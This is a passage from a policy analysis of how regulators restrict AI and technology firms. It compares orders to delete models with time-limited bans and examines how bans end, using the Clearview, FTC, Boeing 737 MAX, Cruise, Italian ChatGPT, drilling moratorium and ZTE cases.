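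The plaintiffs gained more than Abrams suggested, though he was largely right about the company's business in May 2022. Before the settlement, Clearview could have resumed selling to retailers whenever it judged the legal risk acceptable, but doing so now would put it in contempt of court. The settlement left Clearview's government business almost untouched. EFF's Adam Schwartz criticized this in Security Management's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business*, arguing that privacy laws must also ban government use of face recognition, including through contractors like Clearview.

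Clearview's federal work has since grown. In September 2025 the immigration enforcement agency ICE awarded it a contract worth up to $9.2 million, more than 180 times the value of the old Chicago police contract. The award coincided with a large ICE operation in the Chicago area, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. It's unclear whether agents used Clearview in that operation, but the order would have allowed it.

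### Compliance since 2022

There is no public sign that Clearview has broken the order. The ACLU's list of filings in the case ends with the order and includes no motion to enforce it, but this is weak evidence of compliance because nobody has to report on whether Clearview complies. Judge Hamilton wrote that since the settlement, at the latest, Clearview's customers have been only federal and state agencies and their contractors. This is some evidence against private sales, though the judge was giving background rather than ruling on disputed evidence. It is less useful for judging whether Clearview has sold to Illinois agencies.

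Illinois police could also get Clearview results without Clearview breaking the order. The order binds Clearview, not the police, and restricts whom the company gives access to. If an Illinois detective asked a federal agent or an Indiana department to run a search, Clearview would arguably not have given the detective access. Police elsewhere have done this. Austin, Texas, bars its employees from using facial recognition, but its police asked a neighboring department for face matches 13 times, and some of those requests led to arrests. The suburb of Leander, which has no such restriction, uses Clearview, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do it for them*. Austin's rule also covers information obtained from the technology, with some exceptions, but the Illinois order has no such provision. No case of Illinois police doing this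 with Clearview seems to be public.

### What expires in May 2027

The two five-year bars and the promise to filter out Illinois photos all end on May 11, 2027. Neither Clearview nor the plaintiffs appear to have announced what they will do then. The order has no procedure for extending the bars.

The plaintiffs will have little power to object to sales to the Illinois police after the bars expire, because their promise not to sue continues and covers those sales. They can ask the court to release them from that promise only if the law changes to prohibit or limit such sales, so a longer ban would probably have to come from legislators. The bar on private customers is permanent. The opt-out will also remain, so Illinois residents who want to stay out of the search results will still have to send Clearview a photo of themselves.

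## When do regulators order a model deleted, and how does that compare with a ban?

When the FTC orders a company to delete a model, it is usually because the agency believes the company trained the model on data it had no right to collect or keep. The FTC has sometimes ordered deletion without identifying a model trained on such data. The Rite Aid order was unusual because the FTC objected mainly to how the company used AI, and because the order combined deletion with a five-year ban.

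### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC first used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The firm had gathered data through a Facebook app after telling users that it would not collect anything identifiable. According to the FTC, it collected their Facebook IDs anyway, along with profile information about them and their friends, more than 50 million people in total. It reportedly used the data to build psychological profiles of voters. The FTC ordered it to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from them, according to law professor Margot Kaminski's review in the online journal Jotwell. The firm probably had such algorithms, but it had announced in 2018 that it was closing, and it didn't contest the order. The order therefore did the firm little harm, and the case left open whether a court would uphold the remedy if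 a company contested it.

Everalbum, in 2021, is the clearest case of an operating company losing a working model. Its photo storage app, Ever, had a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. The company implied on its website that it used face recognition only if users turned the feature on. But the feature was on by default, and until April 2019 most users outside Texas, Illinois, Washington State and the European Union could not turn it off. Everalbum used their photos and name tags to develop its own facial recognition technology. It also broke a promise to delete the content of people who deactivated their accounts, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton.

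The Everalbum order introduced the term "Affected Work Product," which the FTC has reused ever since. It covered every model or algorithm the company had built "in whole or in part" with biometric data from Ever's users, and Everalbum had to destroy all of them. Because of the words "in part," the definition includes a model even if Ever's photos were a tiny fraction of its training data. It also has no exception for consent. Everalbum could keep the face data of users who had expressly consented, but on a literal reading it had to delete a model trained on that data.

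The next case involved Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, and its owner WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that they had collected children's personal information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, and had kept it too long. Children could sign up alone by saying they were at least 13. In the 2022 settlement, the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete any Affected Work Product and all data from accounts that lacked parental consent, and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. But the FTC never alleged that they had trained a model on the data, and nobody had identified any work product to delete, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* points out.

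The FTC announced two more settlements nine days apart in May 2023. It accused Edmodo, an online education platform, of collecting and using children's data without parental consent. Edmodo had to delete the improperly collected data and any Affected Work Product, a category that again covered any models that might exist without naming one. The FTC alleged that Ring, which sells home security cameras, had let hundreds of employees and contractors watch recordings from customers' bedrooms and bathrooms, and had used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent. Ring had to delete certain recordings from before March 2018, the face data it had collected before then, and the models and algorithms it had derived from them. The allegation about training gave good reason to think that such models or algorithms existed.

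In 2024, the antivirus company Avast, the location data broker X-Mode and the online mental health provider Cerebral also accepted such clauses. All three cases were about how the companies had collected or shared personal data, not a harmful model. Like Rite Aid, Avast and Cerebral also had to tell outside recipients to delete what they had received.

Counting these FTC orders overstates how many models have been deleted, because the deletion clause has become a standard term in settlements about misused data and has no effect on a company that never trained a model. It is still a sensible precaution, since investigators may not know everything a company has built from its data.

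It is also unclear whether the FTC could win such an order in court if a company contested it, since every order after Cambridge Analytica's was a settlement. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* that the FTC's main power to seek injunctions does not let it recover money from companies. Another law professor, Daniel Wilf-Townsend, argues that model deletion survives this ruling because it governs a company's future conduct and takes no money, according to Jotwell. Kaminski suspects that commissioners were building a replacement for the power they had lost. That would help explain why the FTC used deletion more after 2021, but not where the idea came from, since the agency had ordered deletion at Cambridge Analytica and proposed it for Everalbum before the ruling.

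### Orders and demands outside the FTC

Regulators outside the United States have also started to order models deleted. In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that KakaoPay and Apple Pay had sent information about some 40 million KakaoPay users to Alipay, a Chinese payment company, without proper consent. Alipay had used the information to build a model that scored how likely each user was to run short of funds. The commission fined KakaoPay and Apple Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. This is a stronger example than most American cases because the regulator had identified a specific model and knew its purpose.

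In December 2024, the European board that coordinates national data protection authorities wrote that these authorities may, depending on the circumstances, order a company to erase an AI model developed with unlawfully processed personal data.

American states and private plaintiffs have asked for deletion but have not won it so far. Texas sued Meta in 2022 for running facial recognition on Texans' photos without consent, and asked the court to order Meta to destroy any neural network trained or improved with the results. They settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, and the settlement did not require Meta to destroy the networks. Several writers and artists suing AI companies over copyright also want the models destroyed. Their legal basis is clearer than the FTC's, because the US Copyright Act lets courts order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies.

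More demands for deletion are likely. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) recommends data deletion and disgorgement among its remedies for harm from social media and chatbots. It draws on discussions with plaintiffs' lawyers and the offices of state attorneys general, who bring many of these cases.

The FTC may be losing interest in ordering deletions. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador telling a conference in March that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures." One commissioner's remark isn't agency policy, and the GM order the FTC finalized two months earlier still required some data deletion. But the remark is consistent with the agency's decision to set aside its order against Rytr, which it now thinks did not benefit consumers, according to Inside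 Privacy.

### Deleting a model for its data or for its use

Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (forthcoming in the UC Irvine Law Review) that people use the term "algorithmic disgorgement" for two different remedies. Kaminski explains the distinction in a review of the article in Jotwell.

Regulators order data-based deletion because of how a company obtained a model's training data. Everalbum had to delete its facial recognition models because it had misled the people whose photos it used, and it would have had to do so even if the models had been accurate and harmless. The principle is that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing.

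Use-based deletion targets a model because of what it does to people, even if the developer obtained all the training data lawfully. Lee compares it to a product recall. To recall a product, a regulator needs to show a pattern of dangerous defects in normal or foreseeable use, but not that the manufacturer behaved badly. The EU's AI Act lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of AI systems.

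A mother in Florida made both arguments when she sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. She argued that the court should order deletion because the company had trained its models on her son's intimate conversations and because the chatbot was dangerous to its users. Only the first argument depends on whether the company trained on his messages.

The Rite Aid order has features of both remedies. Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast, emphasize that the FTC accused Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly, not of collecting data unlawfully. Yet the deletion clause targeted Rite Aid's images and any models derived from them, whereas a recall of a harmful product would have targeted the software that produced the false matches. A vendor that had trained its matching model before working with Rite Aid, and never retrained it on the company's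 images, could have kept that model and sold it to another retailer.

### Is deletion a good remedy?

Lee thinks deletion is often a poor remedy, partly because it may not address what caused the harm. At Rite Aid, the harm came largely from where managers put the cameras and how employees treated customers. Deleting models derived from those customers' photos would not have made the employees more careful. The five-year ban and the conditions on later use addressed these causes much more directly.

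Deletion can also fail to punish the company at fault. Rite Aid didn't develop facial recognition models, so it had little to lose from a clause about deleting them. The clause could have done real harm only to its vendors, and only if they had trained models on its images. Similarly, if a data broker collects information illegally and sells it to a developer with false assurances, an order to delete the developer's model punishes the company that was deceived and lets the broker keep its fee.

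Lee's third concern is harm to people who had no part in the wrong. Many products now depend on a few general-purpose models. If a hospital's note-taking software and a bank's customer service chatbot both run on one of them, an order to delete it would break both, even if the developer's offense had nothing to do with either. Lee accepts that this might be justified if the offense were egregious or the potential harm great, but expects such cases to be uncommon. Product regulators have milder options, such as warning labels and small repairs, and she would like AI regulators to have more options too. She and Frazier discuss injunctions, further training, and "machine unlearning," a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

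The best reply to Lee is that a company that keeps the model also keeps what it gained by breaking the law. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, made this argument when the agency settled with Everalbum, complaining that it had previously let violators "retain algorithms and technologies that derive much of their value from ill-gotten data." If the worst penalty is deleting the raw data, a company can train a model on it first and still benefit from breaking the law. Gesser and colleagues add that the threat of model deletion should worry companies because a complex model can take years and millions of dollars to develop, and one tainted dataset may have gone into several models. A company might also have to replace its models quickly, since the FTC has given firms 90 days or less to destroy theirs.

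I find this reply convincing for a company like Everalbum, whose technology depended on its users' photos. It is much weaker for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

 

Wilf-Townsend (2024), in *Ordering Model Deletion*, argues that deletion would probably be disproportionate in cases such as the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting the whole model. He would instead ask how much of the model's value came from that data. If little of it did, a court could still order deletion after considering how culpable the company was, whom the order would hurt and whether a milder remedy would work. Kaminski objects in her review that this would bring back the problem of putting a price on privacy harms, which is hard to do. Part of the appeal of deletion is that it avoids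 this problem.

Developers often propose to filter a model's outputs or make it unlearn the disputed data. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that neither remedy can undo the original violation, even if the repaired model behaves exactly like one trained without the data. They may be right about liability, although their argument assumes that unauthorized training infringes copyright, which is contested. But perfect unlearning would weaken the case for deletion. If the repaired model is no better than a lawful one, the developer has mostly just saved time and money, and a court could cancel that gain by ordering it to pay.

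Another proposal is to publish the unlawfully obtained data. An article in Lawfare argued that deletion punishes society by throwing away useful data and technical advances, whereas publication would punish the offender and let everyone else benefit. That might work for some commercial data, but it would be a terrible remedy for the children who used Kurbo or the people Ring's employees watched, because it would expose them again.

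### Which costs a company more, deletion or a ban?

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year in profit from an AI system and expects to keep doing so for ten years. A regulator could order the company to delete the model but let it retrain immediately on lawful data. Or the regulator could let the company keep the model but ban it from using the capability for five years.

Under the deletion order, the company has to pay for retraining and loses the profit it would have made while it has no model. The ban takes away five years of profit, or $50 million, no matter how little retraining costs. The figures in the table exclude interest and apply only if the new model is as good as the old one.

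| Cost and time to retrain | Loss from deletion | Loss from a five-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million, two years | $80 million | $50 million |
| $20 million, one year | $30 million | $50 million |
| $2 million, three months | $4.5 million | $50 million |

If retraining takes a year, deletion costs the company more than the five-year ban only when retraining costs over $40 million, or four years of profit. As retraining gets cheaper, deletion goes from being the harsher penalty to being a minor expense. A ban lets the company keep its model, but a model that anyone could replace for $2 million is worth at most $2 million to its owner, and after five years unused it would probably be out of date.

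Cheaper retraining might also attract competitors and reduce the company's profits, which would make the ban less costly. If profits fell to $4 million a year, the ban would cost $20 million, still far more than the $3 million that deletion would then cost in the cheapest case.

The company may not need to retrain if an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, does the job well enough. It could download that model and resume operating within days. A deletion order wouldn't prevent this unless the public model was derived from the company's unlawful data. A ban on the capability would, because it applies to any model the company uses.

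Lawful data may be harder to replace than computing power. If the company in the last row also had to spend $15 million on photos from people who had agreed to their use, deletion would cost it $19.5 million. If it couldn't get suitable data, deletion would work like a permanent ban and cost the full $100 million.

The comparison also changes if the model has other uses. Suppose the same model earns another $100 million a year from uses that nobody objects to, and the ban covers only the misused capability. The ban still costs $50 million. Deletion stops all of the company's products until the model is retrained, so it costs $130 million if retraining takes a year and costs $20 million, but $29.5 million if retraining takes three months and costs $2 million. For a general-purpose model, deletion can therefore be harsher than a ban when retraining is slow and milder when it is fast.

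These sums leave out customers who switch to a competitor during the ban and don't come back. Their departure could be an advantage in antitrust law. Gal and Petit (2020), in *Radical Restorative Remedies for Digital Markets*, consider temporary shutdowns as an untested way to restore competition in digital markets where conventional remedies have failed. But in a consumer protection case, losing those customers for good could make a five-year ban more severe than the regulator intended.

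If a model can reveal private information or reproduce people's photos from its training data, deleting it ends that risk, provided no copies survive. A ban on using the model only postpones the risk, and someone could still steal or leak the model in the meantime. Deletion is therefore the better response to unlawfully collected data, even when it costs the company little. A ban is usually the better response to harmful use, since a company that used one model recklessly can do the same with its replacement. If a company both collected data unlawfully and used the model harmfully, a regulator has good reason to order deletion and a ban.

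Deletion is also much harder to reverse. When the FTC changed its mind about Rytr, it could let the company offer the service again. If it had ordered Rytr to destroy a model, setting the order aside would not have brought the model back.

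## How do bans and suspensions end?

A ban or suspension ends when a set date arrives, when the operator proves that it has fixed the fault, or when someone lifts the order early. The company can then use the model again, which it couldn't do if the model had been destroyed. AI rules rarely address how these orders end. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explained when operation may resume. Most of the useful experience therefore comes from other industries.

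### When a date arrives

The simplest way to end a ban is on a fixed date. Nobody has to judge whether the problem has been fixed, customers and competitors can plan around the date, and a hostile regulator can't prolong the ban by raising its standards. Clearview's five-year bans end this way in May 2027.

A ban with a fixed end date may expire with nothing repaired, because the firm gains nothing by hurrying. If the firm finishes the repair six months into a five-year ban, its customers still go without the product for another four and a half years. That wait is useful only if it deters misuse or keeps an untrustworthy firm away from the technology.

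Some misconduct can't be fixed by improving the product, though. Clearview's critics objected that the company scanned people's faces without their consent, and a more accurate search engine would not have changed that. A court could not test whether the problem was over, so the parties could only set an end date, make the ban permanent or set a condition such as consent.

### Proving a repair: the Boeing 737 MAX

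The grounding of the 737 MAX shows how much work a convincing proof can take. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, after an automated flight control system called MCAS sent two of the planes into dives that killed 346 people. Regulators and crash investigators then identified seven safety issues that contributed to the crashes, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), so Boeing had a definite list of problems to solve.

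Boeing redesigned the software to rely on two flight control computers at once, and engineers tested how it handled failures. The first round of tests ended in November 2019 and the last in August 2020. Crews from four airlines tried the new procedures in a simulator to check that the workload was manageable. The FAA audited how Boeing had written the software, flew the modified aircraft, and took public comments on both the design and the pilot training. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the training. FAA head Steve Dickson took the course and then flew the plane for two hours.

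The FAA approved the 737 MAX's design on November 17, 2020 and lifted the grounding the next day, twenty months after it began. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required airlines to modify each existing US aircraft before it flew again, train their pilots and carry out maintenance. The FAA also decided to inspect in person every 737 MAX built since the grounding.

Any such process needs a judge people trust, but the FAA had approved the original design. It partly addressed this problem by setting up a board of experts from NASA, the Air Force, a government transport research center and the FAA itself, none of whom had worked on the first certification. The board reviewed Boeing's changes, and the FAA addressed its recommendations on the return to service before lifting the grounding.

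Even so, US Senate committee investigators concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately coached" government pilots during a simulator test of how quickly they could react to the faulty software (Anchorage Daily News, *Boeing 'inappropriately coached' FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max*, 2020). The committee's report alleged that Boeing and FAA officials had "established a pre-determined outcome" (WNYC, *Senate Report Faults FAA And Boeing For Failures In Review*). The FAA replied that the report contained "unsubstantiated allegations" (DW, *Boeing 737 Max cockpit testing criticized*). One coached test wouldn't discredit a review with so many other parts, but it is a reason to be careful with any proof that a problem has been fixed, because the firm wants to pass and knows the system best, and the regulator may also want the episode to be over.

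Regulators can also disagree about the same repair. European authorities cleared the Boeing 737 MAX in January 2021, but Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on it again until January 2023. And proving that one fault is fixed does little to show that the manufacturer is careful enough to avoid others. Boeing had proved that the plane's MCAS flight-control software was safe, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. The FAA grounded many of those planes for about three weeks.

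### Cruise, which never came back

Boeing eventually passed its test. The driverless taxi company Cruise, owned by General Motors, never did.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. It cited the danger to the public and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this.

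The DMV set no end date. It gave Cruise a list of steps for getting the permits back and said it would not approve an application until it was satisfied that the company had completed them. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver at the wheel.

Cruise fixed its software within weeks, but its problems as a company took much longer to address. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars for an update that would keep a car stationary after a similar collision. Its chief executive resigned that month, and in December it dismissed nine executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In January 2024 a law firm hired by Cruise reported that employees had tried to show regulators the whole video, but that internet problems probably interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. In November 2024 Cruise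 admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000.

A month later GM stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Cruise still didn't have its driverless permits in California. GM cited the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the suspension wasn't the only reason, but it had given Cruise's competitors more than a year's advantage. The suspension became permanent, although no regulator had decided that it should be. A suspension until repair can therefore end up harsher than a five-year ban, even though the firm can end it sooner.

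The case also suggests that proof of a fix depends on the operator's honesty. Regulators usually rely on the operator for logs, video and test results. Once they believe it has withheld some of these, a good software patch isn't enough to end the ban or suspension.

### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

Italy's restriction of ChatGPT ended much faster, partly because the regulator asked for less. On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial credit card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry and on March 30 ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate statements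 about people, and did not check users' ages.

OpenAI blocked Italian users from the service. The order gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. After a video meeting on April 5 and two letters from OpenAI, the regulator, Garante Privacy, set out nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*.

OpenAI had to meet seven of the nine conditions by April 30 before ChatGPT could return to Italy. It had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, and show Italian users a link to it. It had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training. It also had to let people object to the use of their data and correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible. It had to ask Italian users their age. The other two conditions,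 an age verification system and a public information campaign, were due after ChatGPT could return.

OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met the first seven requirements, and the regulator announced the end of the restriction the same day, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI's evidence was mostly published documents, web forms and a question about age. The regulator, Garante Privacy, later described the company's answers in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had written that it was still researching how to correct false statements, though people could ask for erasure. The regulator had also asked for an age gate that kept out minors, but OpenAI let in users aged 13 to 17 if they confirmed that a parent had agreed.

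Stopping there was reasonable if the aim was only to deal with the emergency. The regulator had explained in a press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), that meeting the conditions would remove the urgency behind the order. The regulator didn't declare that OpenAI now complied with the law, and its inquiry would continue alongside a European task force, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

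The regulator had much more trouble with the conditions that fell due later. It had required OpenAI to agree on the content of the information campaign with it in advance, but on May 15 OpenAI presented a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and notices in two papers. The regulator objected strongly that OpenAI had not consulted it. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over this campaign, and ordered a new one lasting six months.

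A civil court in Rome upheld OpenAI's challenge to the fine in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It decided the case on jurisdiction rather than on how OpenAI had treated people's data. By the time of the fine, the Irish regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base, so the Italian regulator should have handed over the case. OpenAI responded within three weeks to the seven conditions for ChatGPT's return, but three years later the Italian regulator still hadn't enforced the campaign it wanted. A regulator that cares about a condition should make the service's return depend on it.

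### What the Italian ban cost programmers and investors

The restriction came without warning and applied only to Italy, so economists could compare Italy with other countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They checked whether output changed more in Italy than in the other countries between the four working days starting Monday, March 27 and the four starting Monday, April 3.

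Overall, output in Italy had not fallen. About 23 percent of users recorded some output on an average day, and in Italy this share rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to the other countries, which could easily be chance. Italians did close fewer "issues," the bug reports and tasks on a project's list.

Without ChatGPT, users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treated as less experienced, became roughly 8 or 9 percent more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Possible reasons for this surprising result are that ChatGPT had distracted these users or given them wrong answers they couldn't recognize. The output of more experienced users didn't change significantly.

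There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The year someone opened an account is a crude measure of experience, and four days just before Easter are too few to learn much about a long ban. Programmers could still use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub's coding assistant. Many Italians also seem to have got around the block. Google searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, jumped after the ban, as did use of the anonymity network Tor.

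A very different estimate, that the ban halved Italian programmers' output, has circulated widely. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the research that covered about 8,000 users. That version found that programmers who listed an employer or organization became about 50 percent less likely to publish a software release on a given day, a drop of 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4 percent. The drop lasted two working days. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did programmers without a listed organization. The 2024 paper replaced this version, so the 50 percent figure is not a good one to cite for the ban's effect.

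Investors seem to have reacted more strongly. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) sorted listed firms by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or help with, and matched Italian firms with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Over the four weeks, the more exposed Italian firms lost about 9 percent of their value relative to less exposed ones. Small and new firms did worst. The Italian stock market as a whole didn't change significantly.

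A nine percent fall in share prices is too large to be explained by four weeks without a chatbot that employees could partly replace. More plausibly, investors feared what regulators might do next, or something else was affecting those firms. Exposed firms' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and his coauthors suggest that investors remained worried about future rules, in which case lifting the order did not undo the loss.

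*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version, focuses on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms, and forecasts became less accurate. These are more believable effects of losing a tool for reading and writing text.

### The drilling moratorium

Officials and courts can also end a ban before its end date. In May 2010, five weeks after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 workers, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to drilling in more than 500 feet of water. The order stopped work at 33 exploratory wells in the Gulf of Mexico. Companies that supplied the oil producers with ships and services, led by Hornbeck Offshore, sued. On June 22 a federal judge blocked the moratorium because officials had not justified treating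 every rig as a threat.

The department issued a new drilling moratorium on July 12, to last until November 30. This one covered rigs based on their equipment rather than the depth of the water, and the department explained its reasons at greater length. In practice, the new moratorium stopped much the same drilling. The judge later held the department in contempt for issuing it, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2012 because the new order didn't violate the text of the injunction.

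The department lifted the second moratorium on October 12, seven weeks early. By then it had written new safety rules, and any company that wanted to drill had to show that it met them. The department didn't approve the first new permit for the kind of well it had halted until the end of February 2011. In practice, then, a company could resume drilling once it had proved that it met the rules, rather than on the date first set. Lifting the moratorium early probably did little to make later threats less credible, since the department had used the time to finish the rules and companies still had to comply with them.

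### ZTE and a ban too severe to keep

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. It agreed to pay $892 million, and the US Commerce Department held a seven-year export ban in reserve in case ZTE broke the deal. In April 2018 the department found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees involved and had paid most of them their full bonuses. It then imposed the ban, which barred American companies from selling ZTE parts or software until March 2025.

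Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then wrote that too many jobs in China were at risk, noted that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies, and linked the case to trade talks with China. In June the Commerce Department agreed to replace the ban with other penalties and conditions. ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted ten years of oversight by a compliance team chosen by the department. The ban ended on July 13, after about three months, but the department kept the option of imposing a new ten-year ban.

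The new terms were harsh, and arguably better at preventing another violation than cutting off the company's supplies. Members of Congress from both parties still objected that the president had traded away a penalty. The Senate voted to restore it, but the final law did not. The members worried that a company that is large enough, or whose government has something to offer, could now hope to negotiate its way out of a ban.

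The ZTE case also shows that a longer ban isn't always a stronger threat. If a ban would destroy a firm with about 75,000 employees, officials will face great pressure to lift it, and the firm knows this. A one-year ban on some products might have been easier to keep in place.

### Why the FTC released Rytr

The FTC reversed its ban on Rytr in December 2025 because it concluded that it should never have brought the case. Nobody had repaired anything or argued that the ban was ruining the company.

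In its 2024 complaint, the FTC accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive consumers. The agency's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* identifies three situations in which that theory applies. A supplier may give sellers deceptive marketing material, sell something inherently deceptive, or know or have reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. The agency found that Rytr fit none of them. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a fake one, or that Rytr knew of any. It also acknowledged that someone could honestly use the tool to draft a review and then edit it.

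The agency rejected the charge of unfairness for similar reasons. It said the complaint hadn't shown a substantial injury or weighed it against the tool's benefits. Chairman Andrew Ferguson had argued much the same in his 2024 dissent, saying the complaint's theory would equally condemn makers of pencils and printers.

No one dissented this time. Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only members of the five-seat commission (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). Rytr consented, so the FTC didn't have to give the company notice and thirty days to answer, and nobody in the proceeding had a reason to defend the ban.

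The best case for keeping the Rytr ban is in the original complaint. The 2024 majority alleged that Rytr's tool wrote detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. An honest customer doesn't need that many reviews, and the majority inferred that the tool's only likely use was to help people post fakes. The ban was also narrow, since it didn't cover Rytr's other writing tools.

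The 2025 order is persuasive about the weak evidence in the complaint, but less so about the burden on innovation, since it doesn't identify any useful product that Rytr or anyone else gave up. The Rytr order was the first that the FTC set aside under the White House's AI plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action Plan*. Even if the legal reasoning is right, a firm that accepts a five-year ban now knows that the next administration might cancel it, and may spend less on compliance in the meantime. It can't count on this, though, because the same commission finalized GM's five-year ban a few weeks later.

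### Who else pays

The companies under these orders were rarely the only ones to lose money. By July 2019, Boeing expected to pay airlines up to $5.6 billion in compensation for the grounding (The Star, *Boeing's 737 MAX grounding spills over into economy, weighs on GDP*, 2019). Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the 737 MAX's fuselage in Kansas, laid off 2,800 workers in January 2020 (Catchpole, *Layoffs start rippling through the Boeing 737 Max supply chain*, 2020). Fortune (2020) estimated that the lost sales could take 0.5 percent off US GDP in the first quarter of that year, but the pandemic arrived before anyone could test the estimate.

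The uncertain end date made matters worse for these suppliers. In July 2019 Boeing planned to raise 737 production from 42 planes a month to 57 the following year, and suppliers kept working at a higher rate in anticipation. Six months later Boeing paused production of the MAX. Under a fixed-term ban the suppliers would have known how long to wait, though a long ban might have ruined some of them.

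The ban on ZTE also hurt its American suppliers. Acacia Communications, which made optical equipment, had earned about 30 percent of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, and its shares fell by about a third on the day of the ban. The US government estimated that the drilling moratorium in the Gulf temporarily reduced employment by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs.

Italy's programmers lost far less because they could switch to another chatbot, whereas an airline can't quickly replace a grounded fleet. San Francisco's taxi passengers could likewise ride with Cruise's competitor Waymo or with a human driver. How much an AI ban harms outsiders therefore depends heavily on how easily they can switch. A business that has built its product around one company's model will be harmed more than someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails.

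A ban also does little for public safety if users move to an equally risky product or reach the banned one through a VPN. Harm to outsiders can also shorten a ban. Suppliers brought the lawsuit that ended the first drilling moratorium, and Trump cited ZTE's American suppliers when he defended the company's rescue.

### Can a ban have a minimum term and require proof?

A ban can combine a minimum term with a requirement that the firm prove it has fixed the problem before it resumes. In California, for example, a lawyer suspended for two years or more generally has to prove rehabilitation and fitness to practice before returning. The Rite Aid order came close to this, but it let the company judge its own system.

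The table compares three kinds of order. It assumes that the firm starts its repair immediately and that the regulator approves it without delay.

| Time the firm needs for the repair | Five-year ban | Suspension until repair | Two-year minimum plus proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Returns after five years | Returns after six months | Returns after two years |
| Three years | Returns after five years | Returns after three years | Returns after three years |
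| It never succeeds | Returns after five years, unrepaired | Never returns | Never returns |

The combined order avoids the worst result of the five-year ban, the return of an unrepaired system. It also still penalizes a firm that can fix its software in a few weeks, as Cruise did. The minimum should be fairly short, because with a five-year minimum, a firm that needs six months for a repair could wait more than four years to start.

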